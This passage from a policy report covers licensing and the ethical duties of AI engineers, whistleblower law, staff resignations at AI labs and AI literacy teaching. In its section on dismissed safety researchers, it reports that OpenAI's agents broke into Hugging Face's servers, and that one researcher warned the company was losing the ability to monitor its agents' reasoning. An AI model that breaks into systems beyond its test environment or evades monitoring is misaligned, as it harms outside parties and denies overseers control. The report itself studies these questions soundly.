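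She gives an example of how far such freedom can go. Google built a tool that could identify strangers by their faces and decided it was too dangerous to release. The founder of Clearview AI, who had no real background in AI, then built one from free code and published research and sold it to the police. Under Sharma's scheme he would have needed a licence because he was selling a product, but he might not have needed one if he had given the tool away.

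Licensing also excludes some competent people. When Knight and Leveson wrote, many good software engineers had no computing degree, and a compulsory degree would exclude people like them. Flexner's reforms are a warning about who gets excluded. Sharma concedes that some American licensing requirements are absurd. Cosmetologists, for example, train on average for ten times as many days as the law requires of emergency medical technicians. Her remedies are seats for outsiders on the licensing board and strict enforcement of competition law.

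Insurance could shut out small firms as well. Knight and Leveson found that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year, even for a person with a good record. A large AI company could easily pay that, but a two-person start-up might give up. Knight and Leveson also expected insurers to tell engineers which practices to follow, which would leave courts and insurance companies to define good engineering. Sharma wants the government to restrain insurers for the same reason.

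Licensing fewer people would limit these costs. Starting with high-risk systems, as Mittelstadt suggests, would spare most start-ups. A law that required a licence only for those who sign off on the most capable models would affect perhaps a few hundred people, and a board could examine them individually instead of by multiple choice. But such a narrow licence would not address badly made diagnostic tools, for which Sharma's case is strongest.

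### Licensed professionals who use AI

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A4731, introduced in March 2026, would regulate state-licensed professionals, such as doctors, engineers and pharmacists, who use generative AI in their work. Unlike these proposals, it would not require anyone who builds AI to have a licence. By the autumn it had passed two committees but neither chamber, according to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq.

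The state's consumer affairs division would have six months to write a model policy on generative AI. Each licensing board would then have about nine months to adopt it, with any changes its profession needs. The bill does not define a violation or set a penalty, so a pharmacist could lose her licence for the same careless use of a chatbot that goes unpunished in an accountant. The bill covers systems that produce output with "limited or no human oversight", so a doctor who writes the prompt and edits the answer might argue that her use falls outside that definition.

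Rules for a single profession can be much more precise. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to state that the legal authorities it cites exist and are cited accurately. The rule does not mention AI. It specifies who is responsible and for what claim, and a judge can punish the signer if the claim is false. A rule requiring engineers to sign off on AI models would need the same precision, but checking a model takes longer than the minute a lawyer needs to look up a case.

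New Jersey's approach has a practical advantage over licensing developers, because the boards already exist and can revoke a professional's licence. It could also put indirect pressure on developers. A pharmacist who may lose her licence over a wrong dose has good reason to ask the seller how it tested the software, and to buy from someone else if the answer is poor. But her board has no power over the company, and most people who use AI don't have a professional licence to lose.

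## Can an engineer's ethical duty hold against an employer's interests?

An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous AI system will rarely stop it alone, because her employer can usually find someone else. Her refusal is more effective if few people have her skills, if many colleagues refuse with her, or if the law requires her signature. She can also warn people about the danger, but American law protects only some of these warnings. A bill that would protect many more was still pending in Congress in early November 2026.

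### How many people would have to refuse?

The structural objection to professional ethics is that competition between companies determines what gets built. If one company holds back a profitable product, a rival sells it. Investors then prefer the rival, and a manager who sides with a worried engineer may lose his job. On this view, an engineer's conscience affects who does the work but not whether it gets done.

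How well the objection holds depends on how many qualified people refuse and how many the industry needs. Suppose 1,000 people can do a job and the industry needs 600 of them. If 300 refuse, 700 remain and the work goes ahead. The work stops only if more than 400 refuse, leaving fewer than 600.

A smaller number of refusals still raises the project's cost and may delay it. If 300 people refuse, the companies must hire 600 of the remaining 700, including slower workers and people who hold out for more pay.

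| Change to the example | Refusals needed to stop the work |
|---|---|
| None | 401 |
| Another 1,000 people learn the skills | 1,401 |
| AI agents take over half the work, so 300 people are enough | 701 |
| The project also needs 10 specialists, and only 12 exist | 3 of the specialists |
| The law requires a licence, which 650 of the 1,000 people hold | 51 of the licence-holders |

Engineers with scarce skills have the most leverage over an employer, but that leverage may not last, since high pay attracts other people to the specialty. Requiring a licence reduces the number of possible replacements and makes engineers more likely to refuse together, since every replacement risks the same penalty.

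Organising makes it easier to reach the number of refusals needed, though it does not lower that number. An engineer who refuses alone risks her job for very little, because hers is unlikely to be the deciding 401st refusal. A group can reduce this risk with a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to refuse only if 400 others do.

Support for slowing AI development seems to be well short of 40% of the workforce. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang, one of the three, who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that she and the 1,385 other signatories made up 8–10% of the staff at the leading AI companies. Signing a petition is also much easier than refusing to work.

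### What technologists do with their concerns

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in 2024 and asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help spy on citizens. About 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter further. Even if all 26% refused, 740 of the 1,000 people in the example would remain, more than enough to do the work.

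The sample was not representative, and the question was hypothetical. But more than half of the developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so many had presumably gone along with something similar. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew (2026) that developers now doubt they could find another job, and that people on seven-figure pay will overlook a lot.

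Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied what happens after an engineer notices a problem. They collected 115 survey responses from software engineers, mostly in North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 of them. The outcome depended heavily on how much of the business a concern called into question. When one engineer reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, thought the whole business was wrong but saw no point in saying so, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

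Between these extremes, an engineer's success depended on how much power he had. One interviewee had to write code that rounded off the locations of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested that the program flag borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. A consultant on hospital software had more success. He thought a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

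The study includes cases both for and against the replacement argument. One respondent turned down a contract and then learned that "the company hired someone else". But another heard that a client had cancelled the project after he quit, and a third doubted that his project could continue without him because he was the only competent software developer on the team. These two were like the scarce specialists in the table.

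Money and immigration status also affected whether people felt free to act. Savings or an inheritance made it easier, while a worker on an American H-1B visa who resigns may have to leave the country unless they find another job quickly. Only two participants mentioned unions, but Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need both training to spot ethical problems and the power to get them fixed, especially by acting together.

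The participants volunteered because they had a concern to report, so the study can't show how common such experiences are. Only one interviewee was working for one of the largest technology companies. Engineers at leading AI companies are usually richer than these participants and harder to replace, so they may be better able to refuse.

A broader survey's results were less bleak. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software workers in many countries through a paid online panel. Of the 181 who answered on this point, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among those who had noticed ethical problems in their employer's software, about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene.

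The survey also asked which consideration came first when the employer developed new features, and how this affected the way teams treated ethical issues.

| What came first | Respondents | Said it interfered with ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting deadlines | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Satisfying investors | 25 | 14 (56%) |

These results fit the structural objection, but the groups are very small. With 22 people, the true share for deadlines could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Another 103 respondents said that high quality came first, and they reported significantly less interference, so commercial pressure does not seem to override ethics everywhere. However, people who dislike their employer may be more likely both to say that it puts investors first and to see ethical problems in its work.

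Engineers may also have more influence than they realise. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), an interview study of 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often did not notice how many ethical decisions they were making. Most of these decisions are presumably small, such as which test to run.

### Protests at Google and OpenAI

The best-known staff protest over AI took place at Google in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software helped analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. It then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

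The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, much as the replacement argument predicts. In 2025, Google dropped its promise about weapons. Resignations alone have achieved less elsewhere. The data analysis company Palantir kept its contract with the US immigration authorities, although its chief executive said, according to Widder and colleagues, that he had lost some of his favourite employees over it.

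OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees have when nearly all of them act together. After the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He soon returned. The staff had used their power against the body that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. Many also had a financial stake in the company, so they did not have to give up money for a principle.

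### The resignations of 2026

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same month and wrote that the world was in peril and that it was hard to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving.

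Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, made a more specific accusation when he left Anthropic in September, saying they were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate under such pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that staff who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

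Some colleagues who stayed largely agreed with him. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe, though he considered the risk from present models low. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

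Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that many executives also believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments or other outsiders to restrain everyone. The month it was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman agreed. If the executives are right, an engineer who asks her company to stop is asking for something its chief executive can't safely do alone.

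A company in a race evidently has some freedom to hold back a product. OpenAI scrapped the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, even though its competitors were still releasing theirs. The belief that competition leaves companies no choice is convenient for people who profit from the race, but it is not entirely true, so engineers can argue for holding a product back.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

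In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's staff worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, with Tomek Korbak of OpenAI's safety team as their main technical contact. METR published its report in late August. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues who worked on alignment, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

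OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, published in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not say what else the researchers had done.

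The researchers reject this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property, and the three say he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared.

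Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Companies need to keep some secrets, even from well-meaning outsiders. But a researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to discuss confidential matters, and if the limits are unclear, the employer can later call almost any conversation a breach. A written list of what the researcher may share would protect both the researcher and the employer.

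The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say less.

### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, since insiders have more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model. He also rejected each company's belief that it must win because its rivals would behave worse. The letter was also a recruitment appeal, inviting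 readers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

The main argument against leaving is that the people most willing to object would leave first. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose a reckless release. If 15 of them resign, the share of objectors falls from 20% to about 6%, and the company can replace those who left with people who would not object.

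Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Transformer names four employees known for their safety concerns who apparently did not sign the 2023 letter supporting Altman. All four had left by May 2024, one reportedly dismissed. Ilya Sutskever also left that month. He and Jan Leike, one of the four, had led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI then shut the team down and moved its work into other groups. However, Leike had already complained that the team was short of computing power, despite a promise of 20% of the company's total. His presence had restrained OpenAI less than the argument for staying assumes.

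Another reason to stay is to be able to sound the alarm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sympathetic to this plan but gives three reasons to doubt that it would work. Companies will probably reserve the most important information for senior staff, an insider can sound the alarm only once, and the evidence has to be clear.

The answer probably depends on the person's job. Coxon trained new models, so when he left, Anthropic lost labour for the race itself. A researcher whose tests can delay a release gives up more influence by leaving. Joe Benton chose a third course when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and he wants to inform the public from outside.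 But METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let it in and gave it staff such as Korbak to work with. If every safety-minded employee left, outside evaluators would have fewer people to help them.

Many of these employees can afford to leave. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its staff millionaires and some billionaires. They are far less constrained than the engineers Widder interviewed, although unvested shares are a reason to wait.

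### Who can report a danger safely?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show how little the law protected him. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers AI researchers worry about don't involve breaking the law.

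| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of leading AI developers whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks | A substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive, as it applies to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | In force |
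| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | A security weakness, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to deal with a specific danger to the public | Pending in early November 2026 |

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold, defining a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). The proposed federal law would protect an employee who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used that phrase for decades to protect government workers.

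Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realised before the attack on Hugging Face that the test environment was not secure, and had told a federal agency. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. SB 53 might not have done so, because breaking into one company's servers need not injure anyone or cost $1 billion, and her job might not have been one the law covers. The federal bill would give her a much stronger case. European law could cover her if the weakness breached the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

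SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it might cover Korbak's internal warnings, if the danger was large enough, but probably not his conversations with METR. He would also have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. These rules give an employee a realistic chance in court, but a case can take years and doesn't return her to the meetings where colleagues decide on the next release.

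Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley tried to speed his own bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to introduce it again.

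A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) explain in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The suspension could displace parts of SB 53, which would make the strength of the federal protections more important.

### Would a duty to report add anything?

All these laws give employees a right to report. A duty would go further by punishing those who keep quiet. IEEE and BCS already impose such duties on their members, but the heaviest penalty is expulsion. A legal duty would let an engineer tell her manager that she is required to report, and her colleagues might see her report as less disloyal.

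How much a duty to report would help depends on how many people know about the danger. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one will report it is 79%. If only three know, it is 14%. If a duty raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of a report would rise to almost 100% with 30 people and 66% with three. The duty would therefore help most when few people know, though a company that feared reports could respond by telling even fewer.

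A badly written reporting duty could do harm. If the law required engineers to report anything that might be dangerous, they would protect themselves by reporting everything, and regulators could miss the serious cases. Some would avoid learning about problems or writing them down, which would be especially damaging among safety testers, whose job is to look for problems. A junior engineer could also become a scapegoat, just as a licensed signer could.

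A narrow duty to report would avoid most of these problems. It could cover specific events, such as a model gaining access to a computer outside its test environment or someone removing a failed test from a safety report. The company should have the same duty, so that an employee has to report only if the company doesn't. Protection against dismissal would have to come first, because without it the law would force an engineer to choose between a penalty for silence and losing her job.

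## What are schools and employers being told to teach about AI?

Schools in Beijing must teach pupils about AI for at least eight class hours a year, and employers in the European Union (EU) must help their staff understand the AI systems they use at work. The new policies cover how to use AI productively, judge its output, and understand its risks to society. Governments justify them mainly by citing jobs and competitiveness, though much of the content could also reduce risk. Few of the policies include any check on what people have learned, and it will take decades before most adults have been taught about AI at school.

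| Policy | Whom it reaches | Teaching time | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's AI lessons | About 1.83 million primary and secondary pupils | At least 8 class hours a year | Education authorities, as part of pupils' overall assessment |
| Estonia's AI Leap | Upper secondary pupils and their teachers | No fixed hours | The foundation that runs the programme |
| Finland's media literacy curriculum | All pupils | No fixed hours; teachers work it into their subjects | Schools and municipalities, without national inspectors |
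| US executive order on AI education | Schools and teachers that choose to take part | None | Nobody |
| Article 4 of the EU's AI Act | Staff of organisations that develop or use AI | None | National regulators |

### China's lessons

China's compulsory AI lessons began as local rules. Zhejiang province made knowledge of AI compulsory in its schools in 2023, according to *Китай ввел требования по ИИ-грамотности для школьников* (2026), a Russian news report from 72news.ru. Beijing followed in September 2025. Yang (2025), in *Beijing semester kicks off with a scientific focus*, reports that the city's rule covers more than 1,400 schools, which can teach AI as a separate course or within subjects such as science. The required minimum adds up to 96 class hours over 12 school years.

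Guangdong province expects slightly more. According to the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025), the province plans at least 6 hours a year in grades 1 to 4, 10 hours a year in grades 5 to 9, and an hour every two weeks in grades 10 and 11. Assuming a 40-week school year, that comes to about 114 hours in total.

In April 2026 China's national government told every region to draw up its own AI curriculum, including the number of teaching hours, as People's Daily's *China launches AI empowering education action plan* explains. On 30 November it published a framework for what pupils should learn. Primary pupils learn that AI depends on data and can be wrong, practise asking it clear questions, and look for obvious mistakes in its answers. Pupils in the middle years build simple AI agents and study privacy and copyright. The oldest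 learn about biased algorithms, deepfakes and how online feeds can trap people in an information bubble.

The framework also expects junior secondary pupils to verify the sources and facts in AI-generated content, according to UA.News' *China unveils AI education framework for schools*. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph about river pollution and cites a government report for a figure. The pupil would have to find the report, check that the figure is in it, and notice if the paragraph left out one side of the issue. Checking takes much longer than reading the paragraph, so people often skip it even when they know how.

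Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc ban hành 12 tiêu chí định hình năng lực AI*, a Vietnamese report, lists all 12 indicators in China's AI competency framework. Five are mainly about using AI, such as breaking a problem into parts and giving an AI system instructions. Three are about judging AI, and cover its basic principles and limits, evaluating content, and critical thinking. Another three are about society, and cover putting people first, sustainable development, and AI's effects on social life. The last, systems thinking, could go in any group. This grouping is rough, and a school could spend far more time on some indicators than on others.

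Some of the content on AI and society has little to do with protecting people. The Australian Department of Education's summary of an earlier Chinese guide, from May 2025, lists misinformation and ethical risks under "values", along with AI's strategic importance to the country and "AI sovereignty". A lesson on why China needs its own AI industry could therefore count towards the same goal as a lesson on deepfakes.

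A second Chinese guide from 2025, the Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools*, is meant to help schools benefit from these tools without encouraging plagiarism and cheating. It bans primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own, according to *教育部出台人工智能教育双指南*, a report in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报. The report also quotes Yu Shengquan of Beijing Normal University, who warns that children who hand their thinking over to machines may become mentally lazy. Such a ban can take effect immediately because pupils don't have to learn a lesson first, but schools cannot enforce the ban at home.

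The November framework makes AI literacy part of the assessment of both schools and pupils. Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) reports that officials want schools to judge pupils by their work on practical tasks rather than by a new exam. Schools tend to neglect whatever isn't assessed, but it will be hard to count AI literacy towards a school's rating without giving teachers a reason to drill pupils in whatever the assessors look for.

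### Estonia, Finland and the United States

Estonia's AI Leap, a partnership between the state and technology companies, began in September 2025. Its first-year plan was to give about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 access to AI tools such as ChatGPT, and to train about 3,000 teachers to use them in class. Its organisers expect pupils to use chatbots for homework anyway, so the programme concentrates on using AI and judging its output, and aims to teach pupils to keep thinking for themselves as they do so.

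Finnish schools have taught media literacy for years as part of what the national curriculum calls *multiliteracy*, the ability to interpret and produce texts, images and other media. Teachers cover it within other subjects. A mathematics teacher might show how a graph can mislead, and a history teacher might compare two accounts of the same war. Finnish authorities present this as preparation for taking part in a democracy, so it has the clearest protective purpose of the five policies. But most of the curriculum was written before chatbots existed, and because each teacher decides how to cover the topic, it is hard to know how much a particular pupil has been taught.

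The US executive order of April 2025 is the weakest of the school policies. Schools don't have to follow it, because states and school districts, not the federal government, decide what American schools teach. The order set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for pupils, and directed federal departments to favour AI when awarding money for teacher training. Dozens of companies then pledged to supply schools with tools, money or training.

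### A shared framework and a test in 2029

In 2025, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up an AI literacy framework that countries can use as a list of skills to teach. *中小学如何开好人工智能课程* (穆, 谢 and 胡, 2026) lists its four parts as engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. Engaging with AI means recognising it and judging what it produces. Managing AI means deciding which parts of a job to give to it.

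One competence in the 2025 draft is judging whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. A pupil who asks for three causes of the First World War might get two sound ones and a third that rests on an invented quotation. She would show this competence by keeping the first two, looking up the quotation and rejecting the third. Another is deciding whether a task suits AI. A pupil might let a chatbot suggest titles for her essay but write the argument herself, because the essay is meant to give her practice in arguing.

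The OECD also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and plans to include media and AI literacy in the 2029 round. Pupils will work in a simulated online environment with search, social media and AI tools. This should reveal more than asking pupils how confident they feel, because they will have to respond to doubtful sources. However, pupils who know they are being tested are likely to be more suspicious than they would be when using their phones in everyday life.

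PISA could have more influence than the framework itself because governments care about their place in its rankings. It could push schools to teach pupils to judge AI's output, which a test can score. It will do less to encourage teaching about subjects such as the concentration of power in a few companies, because it is hard to write questions about them that have one correct answer.

### Article 4 and the duty on employers

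The EU's AI Act is the main attempt to teach adults about AI through their employers. Article 4 applies to *providers*, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to *deployers*, the organisations that use them at work. It covers their employees, contractors and others who operate AI on their behalf. The duty falls on the organisation, so employees don't break the law if they fail to learn.

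From 2 February 2025, organisations had to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The Commission explained in a set of questions and answers, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, that an organisation should at least do four things:

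1. Make sure that staff have a general understanding of AI, including its dangers and what the organisation uses it for.
2. Consider whether it develops AI or only uses systems that others have built.
3. Work out what staff need to know about the risks of those particular systems.
4. Design its training around the answers, taking account of what staff already know and whom the systems affect.

If staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, for example, their employer should tell them about specific risks such as invented facts. Asking them to read the instructions may not be enough. But the employer doesn't have to test anyone, issue certificates or appoint an AI officer. An internal record of the training is sufficient.

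The Commission's guidance calls for the least training for people who build AI. The Commission would normally treat someone with a degree or experience in AI development as already AI literate, although it tells employers to consider whether such staff also need to learn about legal and ethical questions. Many of the AI experts in Field's survey did not know basic AI safety terms, which is a reason to doubt that they are already literate. A provider could comply with Article 4 without teaching its engineers anything about loss of control over AI.

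### How the Digital Omnibus changed the duty

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that would have moved the main responsibility for AI literacy from organisations to the Commission and the member states. The Council, which represents national governments, sided with the Commission, while the European Parliament and the data protection authorities objected (Aholainen, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Parliament adopted its own version, which kept a duty on companies, by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

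The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a compromise that keeps the duty on both providers and deployers but weakens it. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
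| What level staff must reach | "Sufficient", in light of their work and background | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| What public bodies must do | Article 4 gave them no task | The Commission and member states must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

Suppose a recruitment firm gives its staff a one-hour talk about biased hiring software, and a month later most still believe the software can't discriminate. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that their AI literacy was insufficient. Under the new article, the firm need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", so it could reply that it had supported their learning and that the law required nothing more.

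The practical change is probably smaller than the change in wording. The Commission had already told employers they did not need to measure what their staff knew, and a regulator would have struggled to enforce a level that nobody measured. The Commission's example about ChatGPT still applies, according to *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, from the Spanish news site OKdiario.

Lawmakers said they softened the duty because the organisations concerned had told them that a strict rule did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and because data indicated that it burdened smaller companies in particular. These reasons are fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu but much weaker for a hospital or an AI developer, and the amendment softened Article 4 for everyone. A separate article still requires organisations that use high-risk systems to train the people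 who oversee those systems.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. Cabral (2025) notes that the AI Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so any fine has to come from national law. The Commission expects penalties to be more likely when poor training has led to an incident. SCL's *AI Literacy* predicts that regulators will seldom pursue a breach by itself and will more often add it to an investigation of something else.

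### Reducing risk or winning a race?

Governments mostly give economic reasons for these policies. China's education ministry says its framework will help the country train innovative talent and become a leader in education, science and technology, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework for primary and secondary students* (2026). Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* links the April plan to a shortage of AI specialists. The American order refers to an AI-ready workforce, and Estonian ministers have also cited competitiveness.

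The EU gives both safety and competitiveness as reasons to teach AI literacy. The AI Act's definition of AI literacy mentions possible harm, but the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* lists Article 4, the Act's AI literacy requirement, among programmes to train more AI specialists and make Europe a global leader in AI.

The content is more protective than these reasons suggest, because the three kinds of content have overlapping effects. An accountant who can spot an invented figure is more useful to her employer and less likely to mislead a client, so even a purely economic policy would have to teach her to check AI's output. Economic motives matter more for content that no employer would pay for. Knowing how much energy AI uses, or how a deepfake could sway an election, does little for productivity, so a teacher who is short of time might well drop it first.

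The Beijing curriculum has three parts: awareness of AI, its applications, and ethics and social responsibility (Yang, 2025, *Beijing schools to launch AI classes*). If a school gave each part equal time, ethics would get less than three of the eight hours a year. *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025) describes pupils in grades 8 and 9 designing "intelligent study companions" with generative AI. As described, this is an exercise in using AI, though pupils may also learn a good deal about its mistakes.

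Most of the risks on these lists are misuse, bias, false information and environmental damage. Loss of control hardly appears. The closest thing to it is the Chinese framework's core idea that humans should lead when they work with AI (丁, 2026, *中小学生人工智能素养框架发布*). This is a sensible habit for a pupil using a chatbot, but it would not help her with a system its own developers had failed to contain.

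Technology companies also help provide the teaching. They supply the tools in Estonia, and in China they worked with universities and schools on the AI handbooks that the authorities released in May 2026, according to Man's *The silicon blackboard*. These companies know the technology better than most teachers do, but they also earn money when people use AI, which makes them a questionable choice to teach children when not to use it.

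### Teachers, and the wait for pupils to grow up

Most schools have no specialist AI teacher. Lu Xin, a vice-president of a Chinese company that sells AI education, told 科技日报 that by the time teachers have mastered one wave of technology, the next has arrived. She also said there were gaps between stages, with young children playing with blocks and older ones learning to program, but nothing for them to move on to. Lu has a commercial interest, but Wei Ying, an independent source at China's national academy of educational sciences, also sees a shortage of teachers. Wei, a researcher there, has said that it will be hard to bring AI lessons to every school by 2030, the government's target, without more teachers, resources and agreed standards.

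In its April plan, China plans to add AI to its teacher qualification exams. This will mostly affect new teachers, and someone who qualified in 2005 may teach until the 2040s, so the plan also includes training for existing staff. Beijing officials say the adoption rate of AI across the city's schools had reached 87.7% by the end of 2025, but teachers at a school that has adopted AI may still be unable to explain how a model goes wrong.

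School reform also takes time to work, because pupils have to grow up first. Imagine a country with equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 77, where every school starts AI lessons this year for all pupils aged 6 to 17.

| Years after lessons start | Adults who had at least one year of lessons | Adults who had all 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0% |
| 10 | 17% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
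| 30 | 50% | 32% |

This is optimistic, since it assumes that every school starts at once with trained teachers, and it leaves out the years a country spends writing the curriculum. Joe Liu, who heads an AI industry association in Macao, told Man that new models and tools appear almost every month, while curricula often take years to develop, approve and revise.

The delay matters less for some lessons than for others. A six-year-old who started school in 2026 will turn 18 in 2038, when any instructions she learned for a particular chatbot will be useless. The habits of asking where a claim came from and checking with someone she knows before sending money should still be worth having. A curriculum meant to reduce risk would devote most of its few hours to habits like these and cover current tools in short courses that teachers can rewrite every year.

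Training at work can reach adults within months, so weakening Article 4 does more harm than it appears to. But neither schools nor employers reach retired people, whom fraudsters often target. *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that EU education ministers called in November 2026 for AI skills for people of all ages. China also aims to extend AI education to the general public by 2030. For retired people, this will probably mean optional courses, and those who sign up may not be the ones who most need them.

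## Does educating the public make people harder to harm with AI?

Education can make people better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement can last for months. There is much less evidence that it changes what they do. Indian pupils who had learned to recognise false news were no more willing, overall, to help fight it. American hospital staff with phishing training clicked on fake messages almost as often as untrained colleagues. Education is more promising against harms that affect people one at a time than against attacks that need to fool only one person out of many.

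### Six hours of lessons in Bihar

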